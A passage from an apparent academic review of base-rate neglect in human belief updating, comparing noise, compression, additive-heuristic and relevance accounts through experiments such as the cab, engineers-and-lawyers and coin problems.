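A correlation between doubt and flat answers does not show that noise causes the flatness. Someone who has never learned Bayes' rule might use a shortcut that gives the base rate little weight, and also say they are unsure of the answer. Doubt would then predict base-rate neglect even if noise played no part. Enke and Graeber take no position on whether noise itself flattens people's answers or whether people move their answers toward the middle because they know they may be wrong.

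To test whether the correlation was causal, they gave a randomly chosen half of the participants six harder problems after six ordinary ones. In the harder problems, arithmetic expressions replaced the base rates and the contents of the bags. In the lottery version, for example, a 10% chance appeared as (7×6/2 − 11)%. In the belief task, the harder problems raised reported doubt by 48% and moved answers closer to 50%.

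The result is evidence against d being a fixed trait of a person, but it doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Awkward arithmetic also gives people a reason to skip part of the calculation, and someone who ignores a base rate because it is tedious to work out has a d of 0 even without noise.

An earlier experiment with 700 people made the problems harder in a different way, by giving only the range within which the mix of balls lay. The correct answer stayed the same, but reported doubt rose by a third and answers again moved toward 50%. Because the base rate was always 50%, the experiment shows only that people responded less to the evidence.

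The default is even harder to identify. If people who are unsure fall back on an equal split between the possibilities, then increasing the number of possibilities from two to ten should lower the default from 50% to 10%. Answers should then fall, especially among people who report the most doubt. Enke and Graeber ran this test and describe the results as mixed. The default matters because it determines which way noise moves a prior. With a default of 10%, noise would lower a prior of 20% instead of raising it.

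Thirty experiments that Enke and colleagues ran in 2024 give better evidence that doubt doesn't only reflect carelessness among participants. The experiments involved about 8,200 people and covered subjects from saving and voting to forecasting. In 28 of them (93%), people responded less to the quantity that should have driven their decision when they were less sure of their answer. The link was statistically significant at the 5% level in 24 experiments. On average, going from no doubt to 50% doubt reduced the response by 33%.

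When the researchers replaced the doubt attached to each decision with each person's average doubt, the reduction shrank from 33% to about 9%. So most of the effect came from variation in doubt across each person's decisions, not from some people being more doubtful than others. Multiplying the rewards by ten changed little, which suggests that laziness is not the main cause. Shortcuts could still be the main cause, because people may use them on exactly the problems they find hard. A cleaner test would change people's confidence without changing the problem.

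### Less doubt near the ends

The same 30 experiments contain evidence against insensitivity to extreme priors. Enke and colleagues define diminishing sensitivity as decisions responding less to a quantity as it moves away from a "simple point", a value that removes part of the problem. When people are choosing how much to work, a wage of zero is a simple point because there is nothing to weigh up. In almost all the experiments, people reported little or no doubt at the simple points and more doubt further away. Their decisions were also most responsive near those points.

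In the belief-updating experiment, the simple points were a worthless signal, with 50% accuracy, and a conclusive one, with 100% accuracy. The researchers varied the signal's accuracy but not the prior. However, priors of 0% and 100% also seem to be simple points, because no ordinary evidence can change them, so doubt might shrink as a prior approaches either extreme. The bag experiment gives this idea some support, since people reported less doubt when the correct posterior was close to 0 or 1.

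If so, linear compression is wrong about extreme priors, because it gives the default the same weight at every prior. If that weight is instead 30% at a prior of 50% and shrinks in proportion to p(1−p), a prior of 1% counts as 1.6%, whereas a constant 30% weight would make it 15.7%. The distortion has the shape that Tong and colleagues derived for noise in stored log odds, so d rises toward 1 at the extremes. The better people handle extreme problems, the less noise can explain any special insensitivity to extreme priors.

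### Noisy memory of earlier beliefs

The objection that nobody misreads a printed number is much weaker when the prior is a person's own earlier belief. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, which reports two online experiments with 267 people in all. One box held mostly blue beads and the other mostly green, in a ratio of 51:49, 60:40 or 90:10. A computer picked one of the boxes at random. People then saw eight beads, one at a time, and stated a probability before the first bead and after each one.

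The researchers showed participants the same beads in opposite orders, which makes no difference to a Bayesian. Participants were more confident in the correct box at the end when most of the beads favouring it came late, as expected if they discount their earlier beliefs at every step. Most people's d was below 1, but in the first experiment more than nine in ten had a d above roughly 0.75, which is much milder neglect than in typical problems with a stated base rate.

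Ashinoff and colleagues then compared two reasons for discounting. People might suspect that the box could change partway through, which would make old beads less relevant, or they might have only a noisy sense of their previous belief and rationally give it less weight, as in the log-odds derivation above. If noise is the reason, people with a lower d should also give more variable answers when they see the same beads again. The version of the changing-box account that the researchers tested does not predict this. The correlation between d and variability was −0.46, which favours the noise account.

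That prediction holds only over part of the range. In the log-odds model, noise in the prior adds τ² × d(1−d) to the variance of an answer after a single update. This amount is largest when d is 0.5 and falls to zero when d is 0, because a person who ignores the prior can't pass on any noise from it. So among people who neglect the prior almost completely, lower d should go with steadier answers. Nearly all the participants in this task had d above 0.5, so the task did not test this half of the prediction.

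Inattentive people might also have had variable answers and a low d. The researchers added random responses to simulated data, at about the level seen in the real data, and this did not noticeably bias their estimates of d. Response times did not follow the pattern expected from inattention either. Forgetting the beads is also an unlikely cause, because a record of every bead stayed on the screen.

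This is probably the best evidence that noise contributes to the discounting of priors. But it doesn't favour insensitivity to extreme priors, because the model behind it puts the noise on log odds, so each person has the same d for every prior.

### Weak evidence that counts for too much

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people who start at 50% can overreact to evidence on average. This should never happen if noise pulls every answer toward 50%. In their experiment, 500 people knew that a computer had picked one of two equally likely decks of cards. They saw the suit of one card and judged which deck it came from. The signal's accuracy, meaning the share of cards in the more likely deck that had the suit they saw, ranged from just over 50% to about 95%.

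People underreacted to signals that were at least two-thirds accurate, as in most earlier studies, but overreacted to signals that were less than 60% accurate. The switch came at about 64%. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. Earlier researchers had missed this overreaction because they rarely used such weak signals. None of the comparable experiments in Benjamin's survey used signals that were less than 60% accurate.

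Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern with noise of another kind. If S is the size of the log likelihood ratio, people perceive S in relative terms, so that the step from 0.1 to 0.2 feels like the step from 1 to 2. They are unsure of what they perceive, and so they adjust it toward a typical strength. On average, they treat S as

0.88 × S^0.76

People then treat an accuracy of 51% as 51.9%, and one of 95% as 88%. People whose answers varied more made larger errors in both directions, as the noise account predicts, although Augenblick and colleagues warn that part of this link may be mechanical.

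A further test suggests that people distort the strength of the evidence rather than the probabilities that determine it. In some problems, one deck was far from evenly split between the suits, while one suit made up either 49.5% or 50.5% of the other deck. If people exaggerated small departures from 50%, their answers should have changed noticeably between those two shares, but they did not change significantly. This counts against the idea that people compress every probability they meet, whether it is a prior, a signal's accuracy or a chance of winning.

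The prior in these problems was always 50%, so the experiment does not show how people treat priors. If people treated the log odds of a prior in the same way, they would overuse priors between 36% and 64% and underuse more extreme ones. For example, they would treat a prior of 45% as if it were 43.5%, which gives a d of 1.29. Such overuse would be strong evidence for this kind of noise, but it is hard to detect because small errors change estimates of d a lot when the prior is so close to 50%.

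### What the models imply for extreme priors

The table gives the prior weight d for each kind of noise, using the example values above. The last row applies the formula for evidence to priors.

| Kind of noise | Prior of 45% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on log odds | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Five mental samples | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Log odds limited to between −3 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
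| Pull toward 50% that fades near 0% and 100% | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Noise on relative strength | 1.29 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

In three of the five models, d falls as the prior becomes more extreme. In one it stays constant, and in one it rises. Someone could therefore accept that noise causes base-rate neglect and still reject insensitivity to extreme priors. The reverse is also possible, since d might fall at the extremes for reasons unrelated to noise.

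At a prior of 10%, the models give weights between 0.59 and 0.81, and differences between tasks could easily hide that spread. At 0.1%, the weights range from 0.26 to 0.93. The base rates of 1% and 99% in the bag experiment are extreme enough to distinguish most of these models, but only if researchers estimate d separately at each base rate.

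## The view that people follow a procedure other than Bayes' rule

Many psychologists think that people usually take in the base rate correctly, but then either leave it out because it seems irrelevant or use the wrong arithmetic to combine it with the evidence. On this view, a person could know that the base rate is exactly 1% and still neglect it. These psychologists reject the assumption, shared by every noise model, that people try to combine the prior with the evidence but have only an imprecise sense of the numbers.

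### Setting the base rate aside

In Kahneman and Tversky's classic 1973 experiment, some participants were told that a group was 30% engineers and 70% lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Participants read short personality sketches of members of the group and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. One sketch described Jack, a careful and ambitious married man of 45 who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. The average answer was 50% among participants told that 30% were engineers, and 55% among those told 70%.

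Both groups read the same sketch of Jack, so they should attach the same likelihood ratio to it, and that ratio cancels out when their odds are compared. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that Jack is an engineer should therefore be 5.4 times as high for people who were told 70% as for people who were told 30%. The average answers of 50% and 55% differ by a factor of only 1.2 in odds, which would mean a d of about 0.12 if they came from a single sketch. Neither prior was close to 0 or 1, so neglect this severe doesn't require an extreme prior.

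An important advantage of this design, as Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel point out in *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*, is that researchers can test whether people use the base rate without having to decide how informative a sketch is. But this holds only for a single sketch, and the published averages pool several. Suppose half the sketches seemed 19 times likelier for an engineer, and the other half 19 times likelier for a lawyer. Someone who applied Bayes' rule would then give an average answer of 46% when told that 30% of the group were engineers, and 54% when told that 70% were, a gap not much wider than the one actually observed. The sketch that fitted both professions equally well avoids this problem, and its median answer was 50% in both groups.

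Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, or "representativeness". In their account, people consider how much Jack resembles their idea of an engineer and give the degree of resemblance as a probability. The share of engineers in the group has no bearing on how much Jack resembles one, so it doesn't affect their answer.

Bar-Hillel objects that this explains how people interpret a sketch, but not why they fail to combine their interpretation with the base rate. It also doesn't fit the cab problem, where the evidence has a stated accuracy and people have no resemblance to judge. Richard Nisbett and colleagues offered another early explanation, that people neglect base rates because they are pale and abstract, while a particular case is vivid.

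Bar-Hillel tested both ideas with a problem containing only dry statistics. Among young adults, 80% are married and 20% are single, and the suicide rate is three times as high among single people. Participants had to estimate how many of 100 suicides in this age group were single people. The correct answer is 43. Of the 37 participants, 43% answered 75, which would be correct if the two groups were the same size. Bar-Hillel then gave 14 variations to about 600 people, with the smaller group making up between 5% and half of the population. The most common answer was always the one implied by the ratio of suicide rates alone.

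Bar-Hillel concludes that people ignore base rates because they think they should. In this account, people let the piece of information that seems more relevant dominate the other, however informative the other is. Information seems more relevant when it concerns the particular case, as a witness's testimony does, or when it seems to bear on what caused the event. For example, a higher suicide rate among single people suggests a cause, but the number of single people in the population doesn't.

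Two studies provide direct evidence that people regard base rates as irrelevant. Lyon and Slovic asked participants to choose between arguments that only the base rate matters in the cab problem, that only the witness matters, or that both do. Half chose the witness alone, although the correct argument was that both matter. Hammerton left the base rate out of a similar problem, and participants showed no sign of noticing the omission.

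The account also predicts that people will use a base rate when the evidence competing with it becomes less relevant. Bar-Hillel replaced the witness with a pedestrian who saw no colour but heard an intercom through the cab's window. In this version, 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue ones have intercoms, so the likelihood ratio is still 4 and the correct answer is still 41%. The median answer from 35 people was 48%, which implies a d of about 0.85. With the witness, the median implied a d of 0. People also used the base rate when it was made to seem causal, as in the story of the two motors.

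Answers to the intercom and motor problems were widely spread, with no common strategy, so a median near 41% does not mean that people had started to use Bayes' rule. Bar-Hillel interprets the answers as showing that neither item dominated, not that people had a definite way of combining the two.

These results are hard to explain as noise. The base rate was 15% in both cab stories, and an intercom wouldn't make that figure easier to read. The noise could instead lie in working out what the figure implies, which might be harder in some stories than in others, but the arithmetic is identical and it's hard to see why a witness would make it harder. A noise theorist could more plausibly say that noise explains why some people use the base rate too little, while perceived relevance explains why others ignore it.

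### Mistaking the accuracy of the evidence for the answer

Some people may reach 80% in the cab problem without considering the base rate, by reasoning that the witness is right 80% of the time, so this identification has an 80% chance of being right. But 80% is the chance of the testimony given the cab's colour, and the problem asks for the chance of the colour given the testimony. Psychologists call confusing the two the inverse fallacy.

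In the cab problem, the inverse fallacy and complete neglect of the base rate both lead to 80%. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, discusses a medical problem in which they lead to different answers. Breast cancer affects 1% of the women screened, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The correct probability of cancer after a positive result is 7.8%. Someone who ignored the base rate but used the other two numbers correctly would say 89%. Most of the physicians David Eddy questioned said between 70% and 80%, which is closer to the 80% that the inverse fallacy gives.

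The difference matters for measuring d. A person who answers 80% to this problem whatever the base rate appears to have a d of 0.33 at a prior of 10%, 0.16 at 1% and 0.11 at 0.1%. This person ignores the prior, yet the falling d looks like insensitivity to extreme priors. The evidence alone supports an answer of 89%, and the formula attributes the shortfall between 89% and 80% to the prior. In log odds, this fixed shortfall is a smaller fraction of a more extreme prior, so d falls.

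### Whether a stated base rate is a person's prior

Mandel also has a more basic objection to calling such answers neglect. A prior is what a person believes about this case before the new evidence, given everything else they know, and it need not equal any published statistic. A woman of 40 who has several risk factors for breast cancer would be wrong to adopt the average rate for her age group. No sample consists of women exactly like her, so she has to choose among imperfect base rates and adjust. Researchers running these experiments rarely ask people for their prior. They assume that it equals the number in the text, which Mandel finds odd when the researchers believe people ignore base rates.

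The engineers and lawyers comparison answers part of this objection. It doesn't matter if participants find Jack more or less typical of engineers than the researchers intended, because the same reading of the sketch applies at both base rates. But the comparison still depends on people accepting 30% or 70% as their starting point. Someone who suspected that the researchers had picked the sketches because they were interesting would have reason to give the group's composition less weight.

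Urn experiments leave much less room for doubt because the researcher describes the random draw that creates the prior, so people have little reason to think that their urn is special. The average d in these tasks is still well below 1. Mandel's objection therefore weakens the evidence from stories about cabs and diseases more than it weakens the case that people underweight priors.

The way researchers present a base rate also affects how much people use it. According to Esponda and colleagues, a 1996 review by Jonathan Koehler found that people respond more to a base rate when they see it change from one problem to the next. In the engineers and lawyers experiment, each participant saw only one base rate. Seeing several may suggest to people that the base rate is supposed to matter, which would fit Bar-Hillel's account.

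### Adding where Bayes' rule multiplies

Even people who think the base rate is relevant have to combine it with the evidence somehow. In one of Bar-Hillel's cab problems, a witness who is 80% accurate says the cab was Green, and another who is 70% accurate says it was Blue. Taken separately, their statements imply an 80% and a 30% chance that the cab was Green. Of 27 people, 14 answered 55%, halfway between the two, and all but one answered between 50% and 60%. Bayes' rule gives 63% without the base rate and 23% with it. These people plainly used both witnesses' statements, but they averaged the two probabilities instead of applying Bayes' rule.

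Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011), in *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats*, argue that averaging of this kind causes much of base-rate neglect. In their account, people consider one number at a time because working memory is limited. They form an estimate from the first number, adjust it for the second, and carry on until they run out of numbers. Each adjustment depends only on the number in view, so the result is a weighted sum:

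judged probability = a × base rate + b × hit rate + c × false-alarm rate

The hit rate is the chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the false-alarm rate is the chance of the same evidence if the hypothesis is false. The weights a, b and c can change with the story and with experience.

In the cab problem, a person might start at the witness's 80% and then move 30% of the way toward the base rate of 15%, ending at 60.5% (0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 80%). These weights are illustrative, but they match the general pattern that Juslin and colleagues found in untrained people, who gave the most weight to the hit rate, less to the base rate, and, on average, none to the false-alarm rate.

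*Controlled information integration and bayesian inference* (Juslin, 2015) gives an example of why no such sum can reproduce Bayes' rule. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should raise a probability of 50% by 17 points, to 67%, but a probability of 91% by only 4 points. The right adjustment depends on the starting probability, and someone who considers each number separately cannot take that into account.

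### How adding imitates insensitivity to extreme priors

The next table applies two sums to the cab problem as Green cabs become rarer. One is the illustrative average of the base rate and the witness's accuracy. The other is the best sum that Juslin and colleagues could find for medical problems with base rates between 0 and 50%:

0.251 + 1.303 × base rate + 0.252 × hit rate − 1.406 × false-alarm rate

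| Green cabs | Bayes | Illustrative average | Implied d | Best sum | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 65% | 0.91 | 56% | 1.34 |
| 15% | 41% | 60.5% | 0.55 | 37% | 1.11 |
| 10% | 31% | 59% | 0.47 | 30% | 1.01 |
| 1% | 4% | 56.3% | 0.25 | 18% | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 56.0% | 0.17 | 17% | 0.43 |

In both sums, d falls steadily as the prior becomes more extreme, even though the person reads every base rate perfectly. In the average, the witness's report adds 56 points whatever the base rate is. A base rate of 10% adds 3 points, one of 1% adds 0.3, and one of 0.1% adds 0.03. Because the base rate can't add less than zero, lowering an already small one hardly changes the answer. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, each tenfold drop in a small base rate cuts the odds about tenfold.

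The best additive rule is quite accurate at ordinary base rates, which may be why people who learn to add sensibly see little need for another method. It fails badly only when the hypothesis is rare. Insensitivity to extreme priors could therefore result from a reasonable shortcut rather than a special difficulty in grasping small numbers.

An experimenter could distinguish adding from compression by improving the evidence while keeping the prior fixed. If 1% of cabs are Green and the witness's false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 1%, a person who compresses the prior to 15.7% and then uses Bayes' rule would raise their estimate from 43% to 94%. The averager, who gives no weight to false alarms, would keep an estimate of 56%.

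### The logarithm experiment

If multiplication is the difficulty, people should do much better when the problem requires only addition. Juslin and colleagues gave 30 students 18 medical problems in each of three formats and did not let them use pencil and paper. The first format gave the base rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate as probabilities. The second gave the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, which have to be multiplied. The third gave the logarithms of those two numbers, which need only be added. All the students learned what the numbers meant, and half also saw the correct formula for combining them and a worked example.

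| | Probabilities | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right without the formula | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| Exactly right with the formula | 3% | 53% | 85% |

Without the formula, the median answer to the probability problems was 70%, compared with a median of 40% under Bayes' rule. In the log-odds format, the median answer was 47% without the formula and 40% with it.

In a second experiment, 36 people learned from feedback on 180 problems. Those who saw probabilities improved quickly, then stopped at about the best accuracy that adding could achieve. Those who saw log odds were close to perfect after 40 problems. Those who saw odds did better than adding would allow, so some people can evidently work out that they should multiply, and do so, when there are only two numbers.

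The fair comparison is between odds and log odds, because both formats contain two numbers. The probability format contains three and requires more steps, which could explain much of its poor results. Adding log odds instead of multiplying odds raised the share of exact answers from 53% to 85% among students who had the formula, but barely changed it among students who didn't. This may be because many of the students without the formula averaged the two logarithms instead of adding them.

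Juslin and colleagues also fitted the weighted sum and a flexible version of Bayes' rule to each person's answers to the probability problems. The sum had a median correlation with the answers of 0.97, compared with 0.75 for the flexible Bayes' rule. This gap is probably exaggerated, because a regression without a constant term usually gets an inflated score on this measure, and only the sum lacked one. When the researchers compared fixed formulas, the results still favoured adding, but by much less. The best sum had an average correlation of 0.48 with untrained students' answers, and Bayes' rule had 0.38. After training, the figures were 0.69 and 0.66. Of the untrained students' answers, 35% repeated one of the numbers in the problem, so many answers involved no combining.

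A noise theorist can reasonably reply that logarithms make the calculation easier, and an easier calculation creates less noise. People can also add −2 to 0.48 without understanding either number, so they don't need to grasp what a base rate of 1% means. Juslin and colleagues call the improvement "nominal" for this reason. The experiment shows that the errors depend heavily on the calculation, which a theory of noisy calculation also predicts.

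Bar-Hillel raises a different difficulty for the view that people add up the evidence. If the weights are fixed, each item should have the same influence whatever it is combined with. But people almost ignore the base rate of Green cabs when the other evidence comes from a witness, and give it considerable weight when the other evidence is about an intercom. Juslin and colleagues can let the weights depend on the story, but then they need something like perceived relevance to predict the weights.

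### Moving by the same number of points

In the simplest form of adding, people move their estimate by a fixed number of percentage points for a given piece of evidence. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, found this pattern among 118 students. Each student saw a grid of 100 black and white squares, with white squares representing successful projects. The computer picked one square at random and tested it with 60% or 80% accuracy. The students stated the probability of success before and after seeing the result. A Bayesian would move most from a prior near 50% and less from more extreme priors. On average, the students moved by about the same number of points whether 20%, 40%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the squares were white. Benjamin's survey lists older studies with similar results.

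Suppose someone always moves their estimate by 15 percentage points after an 80% accurate test. From 50% they go to 65%, as if the likelihood ratio were 1.9 instead of 4. With that ratio, moving from 10% to 25% implies a d of 0.78, and moving from 1% to 16% implies 0.50. Equal steps therefore also look like insensitivity to extreme priors when the evidence points away from the prior. When the evidence supports the prior, equal steps can imply a d above 1. Moving from 20% to 5% implies a d of 1.7, and the same step down from 10% would give a negative probability. Constant discounting and compression both predict a d below 1 in either direction, so researchers could distinguish them from equal steps by analysing supporting and opposing evidence separately.

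The averages may not describe a rule that anyone followed. When the students had up to 30 seconds to study each grid, 35% of them never changed their answers. About 27% of all updates went the wrong way. Some of these could have come from people averaging their prior probability with the test's accuracy. For example, a person at 90% who hears that an 80% accurate test was positive would drop to 85%.

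The experiment also gives some support to the noise explanation. In half the tasks, the grid appeared for a quarter of a second, so students had only a vague idea of the prior. This seems to have reduced the weight they gave it, which was 0.76, compared with 0.88 when they had time to count the squares. But they gave the test result more weight after the brief view (0.35) than after the long one (0.24). Noise that pulls the final answer toward 50% should reduce both weights. Every student also did the brief views first, so fatigue or practice could have contributed to these differences.

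### A wrong model that survives experience

If people misunderstand the problem, experience might correct them. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave students the numbers of the cab problem in a business setting. Of 100 projects, 15 are successes, and a test of a randomly chosen project is right 80% of the time. In each of 200 rounds, the students estimated the chance of success given a positive test result and given a negative one, then saw the actual result and whether the project was a success. They could see a record of all past rounds on the screen, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $25.

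In the first round, 56% of the 64 students answered 80% and 20%, which is complete neglect of the base rate. Only 5% gave the Bayesian answers of 41% and 4%. Over 200 rounds, the average answer after a positive result fell only from 64% to 54%.

In the control treatment, another 64 students saw the same kind of feedback, but Esponda and colleagues never told them the base rate or the accuracy of the test. Their average answer after a positive result started at 60%, which was mostly guesswork, and ended at 46%. They finished closer to the correct answer than the students who had been given all the information needed to calculate it.

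The 54% figure combines quite different answers. By the last round, about 35% of the informed students were within ten points of complete neglect, and a similar share were close to the frequencies they had observed. Those who had begun with complete neglect averaged 61% at the end, while the other informed students averaged 45%.

Confidence seems to explain much of the difference. In another treatment, the computer told students after the first round if their answers were wrong, but not why, and their average answer fell to 42% by round 200. When students could lock in their answers early, half of those who knew the base rate and the test's accuracy did so within about 20 rounds, and only 4% watched all 200. Among those who did not know them, 94% watched more than 20 rounds and 34% watched all 200. Students also learned more when the screen added up the past results for them. Using a model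 of learning, Esponda and colleagues estimate that about half the gap between the two main treatments came from students' attachment to their first answer, and half from paying less attention to the feedback.

People can learn the right answer to a problem without learning to use a base rate. After Esponda and colleagues had shown both groups summaries of the results, they gave them a new problem with a different base rate and accuracy. Neglect was much more common among students from the control treatment, who had learned the frequencies in the earlier problem without ever having to combine a base rate with anything. The other students had partly learned how to use a base rate.

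Noise alone can't easily explain this experiment. Noise should scatter people's answers, yet more than half gave exactly the same pair of numbers. People whose answers are noisy should also be unsure of them, but the students who neglected the base rate completely behaved as if they were confident. A noise theorist can reasonably reply that Esponda and colleagues inferred confidence from how people learned rather than asking about it, and that noise might still explain the intermediate answers. But a theorist who makes this reply concedes that the most common error in this problem has another cause.

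### Urns and taxis

Complete base-rate neglect has mostly been found in problems told as stories, while urn experiments more often find that people underuse the evidence. *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (Kopp, 2025) compared the two kinds of problem using data from 1988. Each of 48 people solved 12 problems, some about urns and coloured balls and others about taxis and witnesses. The evidence in each problem was either one ball or witness, or three that agreed. The base rates were 10%, 15% or 20%, and the balls and witnesses were equally informative. The ranges below cover two wordings of the problems, one in probabilities and one in relative frequencies.

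| | Bayes | Urns | Taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball or witness | 38% | 38–44% | 60–77% |
| Three balls or witnesses | 88% | 36–41% | 71–84% |

With one ball, the average answer was almost exactly right, but only by coincidence, because it barely changed with three balls, when it should have more than doubled. The average combined the answers of different kinds of people, some of whom answered close to the base rate. In the taxi problems, many more people gave the witness's accuracy as their answer.

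Kopp also tried a causal version of the taxi problem, in which the base rate described drivers involved in hit-and-run accidents instead of all taxis. This change made no detectable difference, contrary to Tversky and Kahneman's result and to what Bar-Hillel's account predicts. But the sample was small, and everyone saw both versions, so people may have carried their approach over from one version to the other.

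Kopp proposes that priors and evidence compete for limited attention. In log odds, the prior gets a weight between 0 and 1 and the evidence gets the rest. Urn problems favour the prior, and taxi problems favour the evidence. The students who studied Chan and colleagues' grids for longer showed such a trade-off, giving more weight to the prior and less to the test. But a single weight for each kind of story does not fit Kopp's own averages well. To match the urn answers, the weight on the prior would have to rise from about 0.54 with one ball to 0.77 with three.

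Noise that pulls answers toward 50% can't explain average answers of 36% to 41% when the correct answer is 88%, because it would never carry an answer past 50%. A noise theorist could say that people find three draws harder to interpret than one and so discount them more, but that might explain only an answer that is too close to 50%. To fit these data, the noise would have to affect the evidence much more than the prior, or people would have to fall back on the base rate when they are unsure. Either change makes the prior count for too much in urn problems, so the story in the taxi problems would have to explain why people neglect the base rate there.

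## Whether the weight on a prior falls as the prior becomes more extreme

Constant discounting, mental noise and adding can all explain why people underweight a prior of 15%, but they make different predictions about the weight as the prior moves toward 0 or 1. Testing these predictions requires pairing the same evidence with several different priors. Griffin and Tversky did this in their 1992 coin experiment, and Benjamin and colleagues calculated the weight on the prior that each result implies.

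### The coin experiment

People stated how confident they were that a spun coin was biased 60% toward heads rather than 60% toward tails. The prior for the heads-biased coin ranged from 10% to 90%, and the sample contained five to nine heads in ten spins. The table gives the median answer to each of the 25 problems, with d in brackets. To calculate d, Benjamin and colleagues use the answers at a prior of 50% to measure how strong people thought each sample was.

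| Prior | 5 heads | 6 heads | 7 heads | 8 heads | 9 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% (0.56) | 45% (0.28) | 60% (0.20) | 80% (0.00) | 85% (0.21) |
| 33% | 33% (1.02) | 50% (0.58) | 57% (0.82) | 77% (0.26) | 90% (0.00) |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 67% | 55% (0.29) | 65% (0.31) | 71% (0.07) | 83% (0.24) | 90% (0.00) |
| 90% | 60% (0.18) | 70% (0.20) | 85% (0.40) | 93% (0.51) | 99% (0.90) |

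Almost every weight lies between 0 and 1, so people underweighted priors throughout the range. It is less clear whether they underweighted extreme priors more than moderate ones.

### Samples that favour neither coin

Five heads in ten spins are equally likely from either coin, so people should repeat the prior as their answer. In these problems, the weight on the prior, d, averages 0.37 at the two extreme priors (10% and 90%) and 0.66 at the two moderate ones (33% and 67%). Benjamin and colleagues do not give these averages, which are simple means of weights derived from rounded medians. Taken at face value, they show that the weight falls as the prior becomes more extreme.

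The answers are lopsided. The two coins are mirror images, so people who turn a prior of 10% into 23% should turn a prior of 90% into 77%, but the median answer was 60%. Likewise, people left a prior of 33% unchanged but cut one of 67% to 55%. They seem to have been more willing to doubt that the coin favoured heads than that it favoured tails, perhaps because the question asked only about heads.

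This lopsidedness can't explain the fall in d. Under the linear-in-log-odds rule, moving p₀ away from 50% raises the implied d at a low prior by exactly as much as it lowers d at the matching high prior. Averaging d across the two priors cancels this effect, and d still falls from 0.66 to 0.37.

The fall is steeper than linear compression predicts. A pull toward 50% strong enough to produce a d of 0.66 at the moderate priors would produce 0.54 at the extreme ones. But the comparison rests on four medians with no standard errors, and Benjamin and colleagues warn against taking the individual estimates too seriously. If the median at a prior of 33% had been 40% instead of 33%, the average d for the moderate priors would have been 0.44, and most of the difference would disappear.

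It is also doubtful that people saw five heads in ten as no evidence. When the prior was 50%, the median answer equaled the share of heads in the sample, whether that was 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%. Benjamin describes other experiments in which many people seem to report the sample share as their probability. Such people would take five heads in ten to suggest 50%. Averaging that 50% equally with the prior would give 30%, 42%, 50%, 58% and 70% across the five priors, which is equivalent to linear compression. The medians were 23%, 33%, 50%, 55% and 60%. So the low weights at extreme priors may have come from how people treated the sample, even if they understood the priors.

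Simple averaging doesn't fit the rest of the table, though. With a prior of 90% and eight heads, an average of the prior and the sample share would lie between 80% and 90%, but the median was 93%. With nine heads, the average would be exactly 90%, but the median was 99%.

### Samples that favour heads

Across all five samples, the average d is 0.34 at the extreme priors and 0.36 at the moderate ones, so there is almost no difference overall. With five, six or seven heads, the extreme priors have the lower average weight. With eight heads the averages are equal, and with nine the extreme priors have the higher average, at 0.56 compared with 0.

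The averages depend heavily on the nine-heads problems. Without them, the averages are 0.29 and 0.45. The median answer of 99% at a prior of 90% has an especially large effect. It implies a d of 0.90, whereas a median of 95% would have implied only 0.34.

A deeper problem with averaging over the samples is that the calculation assumes people find a sample equally strong whatever the prior is. If they did, going from five heads to eight would multiply their odds by the same factor in every row. The correct factor is 11. But the median odds rose 13-fold at a prior of 10%, 7-fold at 33%, 4-fold at 50% and 67%, and 9-fold at 90%, so people responded more to the same change in the evidence when the prior was extreme. The estimates of d for informative samples therefore mix how people used the prior with how they used the spins, and the five-heads column is probably the better guide, despite its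 faults.

The variation within rows is a problem for every account in which d depends only on the prior. At a prior of 90%, d rises from 0.18 to 0.90 as the evidence for heads gets stronger. At a prior of 10%, where the same evidence contradicts the prior, d falls from 0.56 to 0 by eight heads. The answer at eight heads was 80%, the same as with even priors, whereas a constant d of 0.6 would give 52%.

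A constant d of 0.6 better predicts the direction of people's errors at a prior of 90%. Given how weak people thought the samples were, it predicts answers of 79%, 85%, 90%, 94% and 97% for five through nine heads. Linear compression gives almost the same numbers. Both curves correctly predict that six or seven heads will leave people less confident than the 90% they started with, even though these samples support the heads-biased coin. But people answered 60% after five heads and 70% after six, far below what either curve predicts.

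Some of this might reflect a reluctance to give answers near certainty, which would also make d look low at extreme priors. It cannot be the whole explanation, because people's answers differed greatly between problems with nearly the same correct answer, as Benjamin points out. In four of the coin problems, Bayes' rule gives between 90% and 93%:

| Prior | Heads | Bayes | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
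| 90% | 5 | 90% | 60% |
| 67% | 7 | 91% | 71% |
| 50% | 8 | 92% | 80% |
| 33% | 9 | 93% | 90% |

The more the correct answer depended on the prior, the further people's answers fell short of it, even though they were willing to say 90% when the spins justified it.

That is good evidence of base-rate neglect, but not of a particular curve, because none of the 25 problems used a prior extreme enough to distinguish constant discounting from linear compression.

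### How far each curve gets toward the classic errors

Murray and colleagues (1987) used such a prior, in a cab problem with 99% Blue cabs, and according to Benjamin they found the same basic result as in the original. But that result cannot distinguish between the curves if people just repeated the witness's 80%.

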